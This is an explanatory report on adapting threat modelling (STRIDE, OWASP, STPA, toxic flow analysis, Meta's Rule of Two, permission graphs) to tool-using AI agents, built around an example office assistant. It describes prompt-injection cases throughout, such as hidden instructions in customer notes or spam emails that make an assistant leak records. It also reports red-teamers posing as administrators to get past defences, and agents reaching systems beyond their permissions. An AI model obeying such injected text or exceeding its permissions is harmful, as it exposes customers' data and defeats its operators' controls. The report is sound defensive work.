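Most of the triggers for review follow OpenAI's advice to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new environment. OpenAI's checklist doesn't mention a change of model, but the differences between models are a good reason to make that a trigger too. The 60-day limit suits an assistant that somebody uses every day but would be too short for an agent that prepares quarterly reports.

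Software can fill in the versions, expiry dates and last run, but a person has to judge the untrusted inputs and expected effects, and can easily overlook something, such as the private data that a web search can send out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare the registry with the live set of agents periodically, which would catch an assistant that someone copied for a colleague without registering it.

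The entry "any email address" is accurate but very broad, whereas the camera's record names two machines. If the company restricted send_email to addresses in its customer database, the owner could make the entry much narrower. Hidden instructions could then no longer make the assistant email an address outside that database.

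## What threat modelling assumes, and how it is being adapted

The office assistant's record lists the outsiders who can send it text and the places it can send data, but not how an attacker could get from one to the other. Security teams usually investigate this through threat modelling, in which people who know a system diagram it, imagine how someone could abuse it, and decide what to do about each threat they find. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traced the company's written methods back to 1999 and described a version that people without security expertise could use.

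### Diagrams and the six STRIDE questions

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* sets out the usual steps. The team writes down what the system is for, who uses it and what it has to protect. It then draws a data flow diagram of the main components and the data that moves between them, and marks trust boundaries on it. These boundaries separate parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. When data crosses a boundary, the system may need to check it or block it.

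The team then asks of each element on the diagram whether any of six kinds of threat applies. Their initials spell STRIDE.

| Kind of threat | What it means | Example from task B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger writes from an address that resembles the customer's and asks about the customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the customer's record on the database server |
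| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | The employee denies sending an email, and the log can't show whether the employee or the assistant sent it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A thief uses a stolen token to read the whole mailbox |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Someone floods the mailbox with long messages until the company reaches its spending limit for the model |
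| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access rights one should not have | A customer's message leads the assistant to open another customer's record |

The questions depend on the type of element. All six apply to a running program, but fewer apply to a data store such as a database. In an example from Microsoft (2009), a developer selects a database on the diagram and considers tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. While thinking about tampering, he realises that nobody has specified who may connect to the database.

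Microsoft recommends at least two hours for a threat modelling session, and expects the team to spend most of the first hour agreeing on what the system does. A well-written threat description states who the attacker is, what conditions the attack requires, what the attacker does and who is harmed. Microsoft also warns that STRIDE can miss serious design flaws, so the team has to question its own assumptions as well, such as that its open-source components contain no malicious code.

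### What STRIDE finds in task B

For task B, the customer, the search provider and the owners of web pages are outside the company's trust boundary. The user, the harness, the mailbox, the customer database and the logs are inside it. The model is inside if the company runs it and outside if the company rents it.

The six questions work well for the parts that resemble ordinary software. If someone steals the token for the customer database, the team can tell from the token's permissions alone what the thief could open. It may find that the token covers every customer, although task B needs only one. The question from 2009 still applies to the server behind read_customer_record: who may connect to it, and can another program on the network call it without going through the harness?

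The repudiation question is another reason to give the assistant its own identity. It also leads the team to check the logs, which the assistant should not be able to edit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs.

OpenAI recommends starting with such discrete parts: credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the gateways that check its requests, and its tools. STRIDE can also help a team identify indirect prompt injection, as the last row of the table shows. But after recognizing that a customer's message might cause the assistant to misuse its access, the team still has to work out which messages could do so and what could happen as a result.

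### Where the diagram stops fitting

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that traditional threat modelling was developed for software with known code paths, predictable inputs and fairly stable ways of failing. Task B departs from this in three places.

The assistant's context mixes the user's request with text written by the customer. A trust boundary around the mailbox doesn't help much, because the assistant can't answer the customer's question unless it crosses that boundary. Software can check that an order number has the right number of digits, but it has no equally firm test for a question, since any sentence might also contain an instruction.

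Filters that look for hidden instructions are not reliable enough to serve as the boundary. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that two think tanks told NIST about attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. Those attackers could adapt to the defence. A stranger sending a single email can't easily do that, but a company may also face attackers who can.

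Microsoft treats the steps that collect and combine the text given to the model as a separate security boundary, which prompts the team to ask who wrote each piece. In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) adds a boundary after the model and treats the model as an untrusted author of code, whose output other software must check before it runs. In task B, that software could compare the recipient of each email with the customer's address on file.

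The data flows are also hard to map in advance, because the model chooses them during the run. Text from any of the four reading tools can end up in a call to any of the eight tools, which gives 32 possible flows. If the team draws the context as a single box, the diagram has only four arrows in and eight out, and it doesn't show whether the customer's record will end up in a reply to that customer or in a web search. A diagram of all 32 flows would include the one from the record to the web search, along with many others that task B doesn't need.

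An element can also change its role between tasks, or even within one. The notes field in a customer's record is a data store, so the usual questions concern tampering, disclosure and denial of service. But when the assistant reads the notes, they can influence it much as a person's instructions would. Somebody could spoof an order from the company by writing a note that looks like one, but a team following the rules for data stores would not ask about spoofing there.

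### New catalogues of threats

Several organisations have responded by giving teams more specific questions. OWASP's guide to agentic threats contains a model threat analysis, four worked scenarios, a classification of threats and advice on reducing them. It defines 15 core threats, including memory poisoning and tool misuse. A team using the guide is prompted to ask whether anyone could plant text in the notes field that affects later decisions, a question it would otherwise have to think of by itself.

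OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 is shorter and ranks what its contributors consider the most critical risks. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists its entries:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
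8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions, and tool misuse as the harmful use of legitimate tools because of ambiguous requests, excess privileges or poisoned inputs. The distinction is useful for task B because a vague request could make the assistant email the wrong person without anyone having hijacked its goal. The list's seventh entry matters little for this assistant because it calls no other agents.

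The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Teams look for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross layers. A poisoned note, for example, starts in the data layer, passes through the agent framework into the model's context and ends in an email to someone outside. MAESTRO gives teams a reason to trace an attack across components, but its layers describe where each component sits and do not change with the assistant's task.

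Longer lists also take more time. A catalogue for use with MAESTRO extends OWASP's 15 threats to 47. Asking about every threat at every element of a twelve-element diagram would take 564 questions, compared with at most 72 for STRIDE. A team couldn't get through 564 questions in a two-hour meeting, so it has to decide early which ones to skip.

MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, catalogues and numbers techniques for attacking AI systems. Its main contribution is a shared vocabulary, which lets companies that record an attack under the same number compare incidents and defences without first checking whether they mean the same thing. Dehghantanha matches indirect injection and memory poisoning to ATLAS techniques, but finds no direct equivalent for an attack that spreads from one agent to the next.

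The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but they also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's newer list fills two of the gaps Dehghantanha identifies in the older one by adding separate entries for memory and for communication between agents.

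### A causal graph and measures from test runs

Dehghantanha and colleagues propose a causal threat graph to connect individual threats. Each node is a stage in the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow shows how one compromised stage can affect the next. They label the arrows with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires, and mark where a defence could interrupt the attack.

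For task B, one chain could start with a customer typing a note that contains a hidden instruction into the company's records. The assistant reads the record, which brings the note into its context, and the model follows the instruction and puts the record into a search query. The first step requires that customers can write notes, and the last requires that search_web is still available after the assistant has opened the record. The company can break the chain by removing either condition. A STRIDE table that lists the database and the search tool separately could easily miss the connection between them.

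Dehghantanha also distinguishes between those who may control the start of a chain: ordinary outsiders, people who supply content, people who tamper with the supply chain, insiders, and attackers who control a service the agent relies on. Someone who supplies content may never use the agent, so a diagram that shows only its users would omit them.

The proposed measures include two that are easy to confuse. The unsafe action rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy at least once, and the policy adherence rate (PAR) is the share of all its actions that comply:

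$$UAR = \frac{\text{scenarios with a violation}}{\text{all scenarios}}, \qquad PAR = \frac{\text{compliant actions}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Suppose the company tests the assistant in 100 scenarios, the assistant takes ten actions in each, and in five scenarios one of those actions leaks a record. The unsafe action rate, counted per scenario, is 5%, while policy adherence, counted per action, is 99.5%. The second figure makes the assistant seem much safer, although both are based on the same five leaks.

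Dehghantanha suggests repeating each scenario and counting it as a failure if any run fails, because an attacker can often try again. An attack that succeeds in 5% of independent runs has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A third measure, the privilege-escalation distance, comes from the graph. It is the length of the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action:

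$$PED = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} dist_G(u, \pi)$$

Here $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, and $dist_G$ is the number of arrows on the shortest path through graph $G$. In task B, the customer's message goes to the context, then the model, then send_email, so the distance is 3. A policy check before send_email would raise it to 4. Dehghantanha interprets a higher number as more barriers. However, every arrow normally counts the same, so a check that approves everything would improve the score as much as one that works.

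The definition also treats the graph as fixed for each deployment. The assistant therefore gets the same distance for all three tasks, even if the harness withholds send_email during task A, leaving no path to it.

### Starting from outcomes

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with outcomes rather than with ways to attack, as a catalogue does. They recommend it because they think security risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components and that analysing components alone is insufficient. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA to prevent accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. The agencies also recommend a security version, STPA-Sec, and a related method for investigating incidents, CAST.

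STPA has four steps. First, the team decides which losses are unacceptable and identifies the system states that could lead to them. Next, it diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. It then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a loss in some circumstances. Finally, it works out why a controller might issue such a command, or why a safe command might go wrong.

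For task B, the company might choose to prevent two losses, a stranger getting a customer's private data and a customer coming to harm because of a wrong or missing answer. The user controls the assistant through requests, and the assistant controls the mail system through send_email. Using the method, the company considers four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for send_email |
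|---|---|
| The assistant takes it when it should not | It sends the customer's record to another person |
| The assistant does not take it when it should | It never answers, and the customer misses the deadline for returning a dangerous product |
| The assistant takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It answers before the user has confirmed which of two customers with the same name asked |
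| The assistant stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps replying to the customer's automatic reply |

The problem in the first row could have several causes. A hidden instruction might supply the other person's address, the assistant might confuse two customers, or the address on file might now belong to someone else. The company could require that once the assistant opens a customer's record, send_email accepts only that customer's address until the task ends. This would block an address supplied by a hidden instruction, and often one from a confusion between customers, without anyone having to predict the attacker's wording. It would not help with an outdated address.

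Two of these causes involve no attacker. STRIDE focuses on deliberate abuse, so a team using it might not look for them, but the customer's loss is the same. Researchers at Princeton similarly argued to NIST that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking the system.

The analysis still depends on which control actions the team lists. If the team lists send_email but not search_web, it will miss the customer's record leaving in a search query.

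Microsoft similarly advises teams working on AI systems to start by deciding which actions the system should never take, and to set priorities by impact alone instead of impact multiplied by likelihood. At a very large scale, something that happens once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day. An assistant that handles 200 messages a day would encounter such an event only about once in 14 years, so Microsoft's argument from scale doesn't apply to it directly. But that estimate assumes ordinary messages, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it every day.

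### Whether the newer methods find more threats

No published trial seems to compare these methods on agents. A convincing trial would give several teams the same assistant with known weaknesses, assign some of them STRIDE alone and others a newer method, and count the real threats each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from experience. Shostack reported that Microsoft's methods had been effective at finding flaws in product designs, but he worked there and was describing conventional products. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, published a list of agent failures based largely on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling by teams across Microsoft and the company's early experience. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes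 the team's June 2026 update, which followed a year of staged attacks. Those attacks are a better basis for the list than interviews, but they don't show that teams who use it will find more threats.

The research behind the catalogues is also uneven. Dehghantanha started with about 100 candidate sources, read around 40 in full and graded the evidence. Peer-reviewed studies supported most of the findings on attacks through tools and retrieved documents. Evidence for defences against threats that involve several agents or develop over a system's lifetime came largely from preprints. A team can therefore be more confident that hostile documents are a real danger than that a recommended defence for a network of agents will work.

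For now, a team can reasonably choose a method by how long it takes and what kind of gap the team wants to fill. Reading ten risk names takes a few minutes and may remind someone of a risk they had forgotten. STPA takes much longer, so it is easier to justify for the refund in task C than for the summary in task A, unless the assistant has access to all eight tools while writing that summary.

### Extending existing practice or replacing it

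*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises for NIST what companies, researchers and others wrote about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted more than 80 substantive responses. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took that view. Many respondents still considered agents different in kind from ordinary software, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and fast action over many steps. CNAS, a national security think tank, likewise told NIST that many of the underlying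 questions are old but that agents add distinct challenges.

Companies that have built their security programmes around NIST's frameworks have a financial reason to want those frameworks extended, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from the number of responses. Wallsten and Oh Lam see a different economic risk. If NIST adopts one company's design for agent identity, other companies will have to build around it, and even a voluntary standard may become a practical requirement through lawsuits, insurance and government contracts.

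The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners criticise component-level analysis but also favour established frameworks. These positions are compatible because a company can keep its access controls, incident response and monitoring while changing how it looks for threats.

OpenAI also wants security teams to keep using STRIDE, ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK, a related catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. In its view, the largest practical change is to think of the agent as an actor within the company, and not only as a service that connects to a model. A team would mainly ask whether a service's connections are authentic and its data is protected, but with an agent it also asks whom the agent works for, what that person asked it to do and who might mislead it.

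The comparison with an employee has limits. A new employee who saw instructions in a customer's note to email the record elsewhere might find them strange and would probably ask a colleague. The assistant may not ask, and if the company runs a hundred copies, the same note could mislead all of them. OpenAI therefore relies on limits outside the model. It advises tracing the path from untrusted text to a harmful effect, then finding the independent control that stops it. A team can reasonably start with separate components as long as it goes on to do this.

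Some changes will require more than adding entries to a checklist. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If the assistant uses valid credentials to send a record to the wrong customer, nobody has broken in, but the company still needs to investigate.

There is a strong case for extending STRIDE rather than replacing it, because it found real problems with the assistant's credentials, tool servers and logs that a new method would have to find again. But a company that only adds prompt injection to its yearly review would keep the assumption that causes the most trouble, which is that one diagram can describe the assistant in every task until the next review. The analysis needs to cover tasks as well as components, and the company needs to revisit it more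 often.

### Events that should reopen a threat model

Microsoft describes threat modelling for AI as an ongoing practice rather than a one-time checklist. This is hard to do unless a team knows which events should prompt a review. The assistant's inventory record already lists some of these triggers, based on OpenAI's advice, and OpenAI also considers changes in a tool's actions or input format relevant to security. To update the threat model, the team also needs to know what to examine after each event.

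| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| A tool gains a new action, destination or input format | What the assistant could now change or send out |
| Two tools become available together for the first time | Whether one can read private data that the other can send |
| The assistant starts reading a new source that outsiders can write to | Which tasks bring that text into the context |
| Someone turns on memory or connects another agent | Whether text from one task can affect another |
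| The company removes an approval or raises the refund limit | The worst thing the assistant can complete alone |
| The company switches to another model | Test results for each kind of attack, even if the diagram is the same |
| Users start giving the assistant a new kind of task | The data and actions the task needs, and the losses it could cause |
| An attack succeeds, or a control blocks one | The assumption that turned out to be wrong |

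A team can automate part of the review. Dehghantanha proposes running security tests whenever models, instructions or policies change, and blocking a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points for any kind of attack. This threshold is useful only if each attack is tested enough times. With 100 trials per attack, Dehghantanha's example, and a true rate of 5% both before and after the change, the measured rate would rise by more than two points by chance in about one comparison in five. Dehghantanha also recommends confidence intervals, which would help the team recognise such false alarms.

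Other changes, such as a web page offering the assistant a new tool in the middle of task B, happen too quickly for the security team to hold a two-hour meeting before the next step. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Until then, the assistant would have to answer the customer without the new tool, or stop and ask the user for help.

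## Mapping every path the permissions allow

A program can take a list of the assistant's tools and permissions and compute every access path they allow before the agent runs, without predicting which paths the model will take. It can redraw the diagram in seconds whenever a tool changes, while a security team can't meet every time.

### From network attack graphs to agents

Security teams already use programs of this kind on networks. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps by which an intruder could get from a starting point to a target. MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs, derives them from facts and rules. For the camera, the facts might be:

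- An attacker controls the camera.
- The camera may connect to the recorder.
- The recorder has a flaw that lets anyone who connects to it run code.

One rule could be that whoever controls a machine can take over any flawed machine it is allowed to connect to. The program combines this rule with the three facts and derives a new one, that the attacker can control the recorder. It then applies the rule again from the recorder, and stops when no rule adds a new fact. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses MulVAL to guide an agent that looks for security holes. It marks each step of a path as either a fact or the use of a rule, so a person can check why the step is possible. If the owner repairs the recorder, the third fact disappears, along with every step that depended on it.

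The main rule for an agent is to assume that once an attacker's text enters the context, the attacker can cause any call the harness would execute. This is the worst case, since models often ignore such text, but Dehghantanha advises operators to treat any malicious instruction that reaches the model as one it may follow. An owner can repair the recorder, but no update so far makes a model ignore hostile text every time, so the rule always applies.

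The graph has to combine information about who gave whom permission to do what with information about where content came from and where it can go. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping these in separate graphs, one for authority and one for content. A tool like read_email belongs in both, because the assistant has permission to call it and it brings in strangers' text.

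The authority graph is the more familiar of the two graphs. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it consists of pairs such as user A and user A's calendar, and a missing pair means no access. A company can build most of it from the access settings it already has. The content graph takes more work because somebody has to decide what each tool can bring in or send out.

### Labels and toxic flows

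Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against letting one agent take in outside text, read private data and send something out, as the office assistant can. The labels come from these three abilities. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, listed 17 products in which people had reported attacks exploiting this combination, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. A user who combines tools from different suppliers gets no such help, because no single supplier is responsible for the combination.

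Six weeks later, Invariant Labs (2025), a security research company that Snyk had just bought, turned the warning into a method called toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that leads from an attacker's instructions to a harmful result, even if each tool works as intended. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes the steps:

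1. List the agent's servers and tools, and the outside systems they reach.
2. Connect them in a graph of which components can call which tools and where the results can go.
3. Label the points where untrusted people can influence the instructions, where the data is sensitive, and where something leaves the company's control.
4. Search for paths that include all three.
5. Score each path, for example by how sensitive the data is and where it could end up.
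6. Repeat the analysis whenever the agent, its tools or their settings change.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* distinguishes two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak needs an untrusted source, a private source and an outbound tool, and one tool may fill several of these roles. A destructive flow needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. For the office assistant, a hostile email that leads to a refund is a destructive flow, even if no private data leaves the company.

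Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis must consider all possible combinations of tools. The assistant's eight tools form 255 combinations, and every further tool roughly doubles that number. With these labels, though, the program only has to check the full set of tools, which contains every path found in any smaller set because adding a tool never removes a path.

Snyk offers a scanner that does this on a user's machine. It finds the installed agents, connects to their MCP servers and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. The scanner has to start a local server to get its tool descriptions, so scanning a malicious server runs the attacker's program. Snyk therefore advises scanning untrusted servers in an isolated environment.

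The scanner can also run in the background at regular intervals, like the weekly scans for printers, so it will usually miss a tool that a web page offers for two minutes. It warns when a tool's description changes, but the malicious updates that Kan and colleagues tested kept the old description and would not trigger that warning.

A company with an agent's source code can build a more detailed graph. *AgentFlow* (2026) searches the code for cases where text from a prompt can influence an agent that can call a sensitive tool, and the influenced text can end up in the values passed to that tool. It also follows such text from one agent to the next. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) extends code analysis past a fixed list of dangerous operations, because an agent's behaviour can also depend on its memory, its own plans and messages from other agents.

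*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' review of new techniques, calls toxic flow analysis a primary way to find unsafe data paths and no longer limits it to MCP. This is expert opinion, not the result of a trial. Snyk sells security products based on the method, and Invariant Labs' announcement gives no error rates.

### The office assistant's leak paths

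The labels make it possible to count the ways the assistant could leak data. Three of its tools bring in text that outsiders may have written: read_email, search_web and read_customer_record. Three read private data: read_email, read_customer_record and check_calendar. Two can send data out: search_web and send_email. A leak path takes one tool from each group, so the number of paths is

$$U \times P \times O = 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$$

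where $U$ is the number of untrusted sources, $P$ the number of private sources and $O$ the number of outbound tools. In one of the 18, a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the user's other email to an outside address. This path uses read_email in two roles and send_email in the third.

For a single task, the untrusted sources are those the assistant must read to complete it. The private sources and outbound tools are all those a hijacked assistant could call. The table assumes that task B does not require a web search.

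| Situation | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Outbound tools | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any task, all eight tools | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Task A, all eight tools callable | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Task A, only its own tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task B, all eight tools callable | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Task B, only its own tools | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Task A has no leak paths when the assistant has only that task's tool, because read_email can't send anything. Task B always has some, because the assistant has to read the customer's message and record and then send an answer. If the answer also requires a web search, the number of leak paths with only task B's tools rises from 4 to 12, because search_web is both an untrusted source and an outbound tool.

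Task C has the same leak paths as task B, 12 and 4. It also has two destructive paths to issue_refund, one from the customer's message and one from the customer's record. Task A has one destructive path if all eight tools are callable and none if only read_email is.

This count corrects a mistake in the risk-weighted tool counts, which gave the four reading tools a combined score of zero. Those four tools have nine leak paths, because search_web can send out anything the others read.

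The count treats all paths alike, although an email to an attacker's address is a more dependable way to steal data than a search query that only the search company sees. Eighteen paths are therefore not three times as dangerous as six. The count also depends on a complete list of outbound channels. For example, if the application loads images from addresses the model wrote, task A has one leak path instead of none.

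### The Rule of Two

A team can also use the same three labels as a design rule, without drawing a graph. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a request needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person must supervise the agent or the developers must add another reliable check. Meta wants developers to follow the rule until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

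Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages. The rule therefore covers refunds, which involve a sensitive system and move money even if no data leaks. It would also cover an assistant that could only read email and rearrange the calendar.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the one in this comparison. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developers can remove any one of the three properties by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, running it in a test environment with no real data, or requiring a person to check each draft before it goes to a new recipient.

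Task A has only the first two properties if it is given only its own tool, so it satisfies the rule. Tasks B and C have all three, so a person would have to approve the email or the refund. Reading only messages from trusted senders wouldn't help a customer service department much, since most of its messages come from people it doesn't know.

An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session, as long as hostile text still can't lead to harm. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data. It then gets access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate, so the web text still in its context can't make it send anything out.

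In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, an AWS executive and a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, similarly advise companies not to give any single component all three abilities. That works only if the components can't pass text to each other. Suppose one agent reads customers' messages, another reads their records, and a third sends email. If they exchange free text, a hidden instruction can travel through all three, so a team has to apply the check to the whole connected system.

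Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The rule is also coarse. An assistant that can open one customer's record and write only to that customer has all three properties, as does one that can open every record and write to anyone. The rule therefore requires supervision for both, although the first could do far less harm.

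### When permissions can change

The path counts apply only if permissions stay the same while the agent runs. If agents can create helpers and pass on access, the mapping program also has to work out which permissions could exist later. Computer scientists studied this question for operating systems in the 1970s, and the answer depends on the rules for passing on access.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented permissions as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might use, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A system also has commands that change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not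 have it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every table and every set of commands. The proof shows how to write commands that make the table imitate any computer program. Each row represents one position in the program's memory, and the rights in its cells record what is stored there. The commands add the forbidden right only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

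The result depends on very flexible commands. If no command can create a row or column, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program can in principle check them all. A program can also answer the question if each command makes only one change to the table, though this can take a long time.

The take-grant model restricts the rules further, which makes the question easy. It represents permissions as a graph in which arrows connect the parties to each other and to the things they can use. Four rules can change the graph:

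- **Take:** if X has a take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has a grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights.

Lipton and Snyder, in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), showed that a program can determine, in time proportional to the size of the graph, who could obtain a right. If every party can act and is willing to cooperate, the program only has to check whether take and grant arrows, followed in either direction, connect a party to someone who has the right.

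Suppose the assistant has a grant right over a billing agent, and only the billing agent may issue refunds. The assistant can still acquire the refund right, even though its grant right only lets it give rights to the billing agent, not take them. It creates a helper that it fully controls and gives the billing agent a grant right over that helper. The billing agent then passes the refund right to the helper, and the assistant takes it from there. A reviewer who looked only at the assistant's original permissions could easily miss this route.

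Neither result settles whether a team can map an AI agent. The first applies to a whole class of systems, so a particular one may still be possible to analyse. It was about ordinary operating systems, and companies still keep useful lists of what their computers can do. If an assistant has eight fixed tools and no way to pass on access, the team can answer the safety question just by reading the assistant's settings. The question becomes harder if agents can write their own tools or change their own access rules.

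The take-grant model shows how far a right could spread but not what its holder will do with it. For example, an assistant that already has permission to send email can send the wrong email without gaining any new right. Neither model includes text either, so they can't represent an email that changes how the assistant uses the rights it already has.

The more recent *FAVA* (2026) checks whether a graph lets data with a given label reach a forbidden destination. If the graph is finite and the policy is fixed, any set of permissions that passes the check is guaranteed to obey every rule in the policy. FAVA repeats the check as the agent runs and new events extend the graph. The guarantee covers only what is in the graph, so a real leak could still go undetected if a tool is missing or a label is wrong.

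### Whether a worst-case map is enough

These methods support a serious objection to the claim that static maps fall short. The objection is that although nobody can predict which paths an agent will take, this doesn't matter if the agent has few permissions. A company would map every path the permissions allow, then reduce the permissions until it can accept every path that remains. The camera's owner does much the same without predicting what the camera will film. If the agent has only read_email for task A, no wording in an email can produce a refund, as long as the harness refuses every other call.

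Practical tests give the objection some support. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team examined several agents over six months. The successful attacks mostly exploited the same few weaknesses: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, it could connect to any outside address, or its passwords and keys were readable.

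When an agent could connect only to approved addresses, the testers had to work entirely through its chat interface. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to get past output filters and restart sessions after the agent began refusing. Instructions to the model and a second model acting as a judge gave much weaker protection. The testers often succeeded by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

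But the network limits did not stop every leak. The testers gradually led the agent to reveal several secrets in its chat replies. A map that counted only network connections as outbound channels would have missed this. Snyk also counts the model's reply as a possible channel if the recipient is untrusted, so a more careful map would have shown the problem. NVIDIA's recommended remedy, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment altogether, also fits the objection.

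The objection also assumes that agents can reach only what their permissions allow, but in incidents during 2026 agents reached systems that nobody had given them access to. A map computed from permissions leaves out any system an agent can reach only by getting around those permissions.

### Too many paths and wrong labels

A company can review the four paths of task B in an afternoon, but by the same formula, an agent with 20 untrusted sources, 30 private sources and 10 outbound tools has 6,000 leak paths. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 paths from installable skills to sensitive operations. Testing confirmed 104 vulnerabilities. At ten minutes per path, a person would need about 260 hours to review all 1,566 paths.

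The unconfirmed paths may still be unsafe, because each test required a complete run of an agent, which limited how many the testers could try. But a security team with 1,566 warnings will be tempted to discard the ones that look unlikely. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) uses rules that deliberately include too many chains of tools, then has a language model remove the implausible ones. This makes the list manageable, but the map no longer covers everything the permissions allow. An attacker can look for a way to use a chain that the model discarded.

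Some permitted paths are hard to use. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each made of three real MCP tools, and tried to steal data through each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools for copying web pages, reading work plans and naming folders in a music collection, and the researchers found it hard to make the model use them together. In a separate test of one chain, every attack failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A map based on permissions would be the same for all four models. These models are about a year old, and the test used only three attack wordings, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to other wordings.

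Labels are another source of error. In their census of MCP tools, Zhao and colleagues flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky based on their descriptions, but confirmed only 1,062 when they ran them. The other labels may still be correct, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others failed to run or needed complicated setups.

Three human reviewers checked the language model's labels. Judged by their majority vote, 85.5% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it found 98% of the labels it should have. Wrong labels waste time, but missing labels matter more because a path through an unlabelled tool never appears on the map. If an agent has 50 tools that each need one label, and the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one label is missing. The reviewers saw only the tools' descriptions, so they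 could also miss anything a tool does that its description omits.

The count of 18 leak paths assumes that check_calendar returns only entries made by the user, which depends on a setting that is easy to forget. If outsiders can send invitations that appear in the calendar, check_calendar becomes a fourth untrusted source, and the number of leak paths rises to 24.

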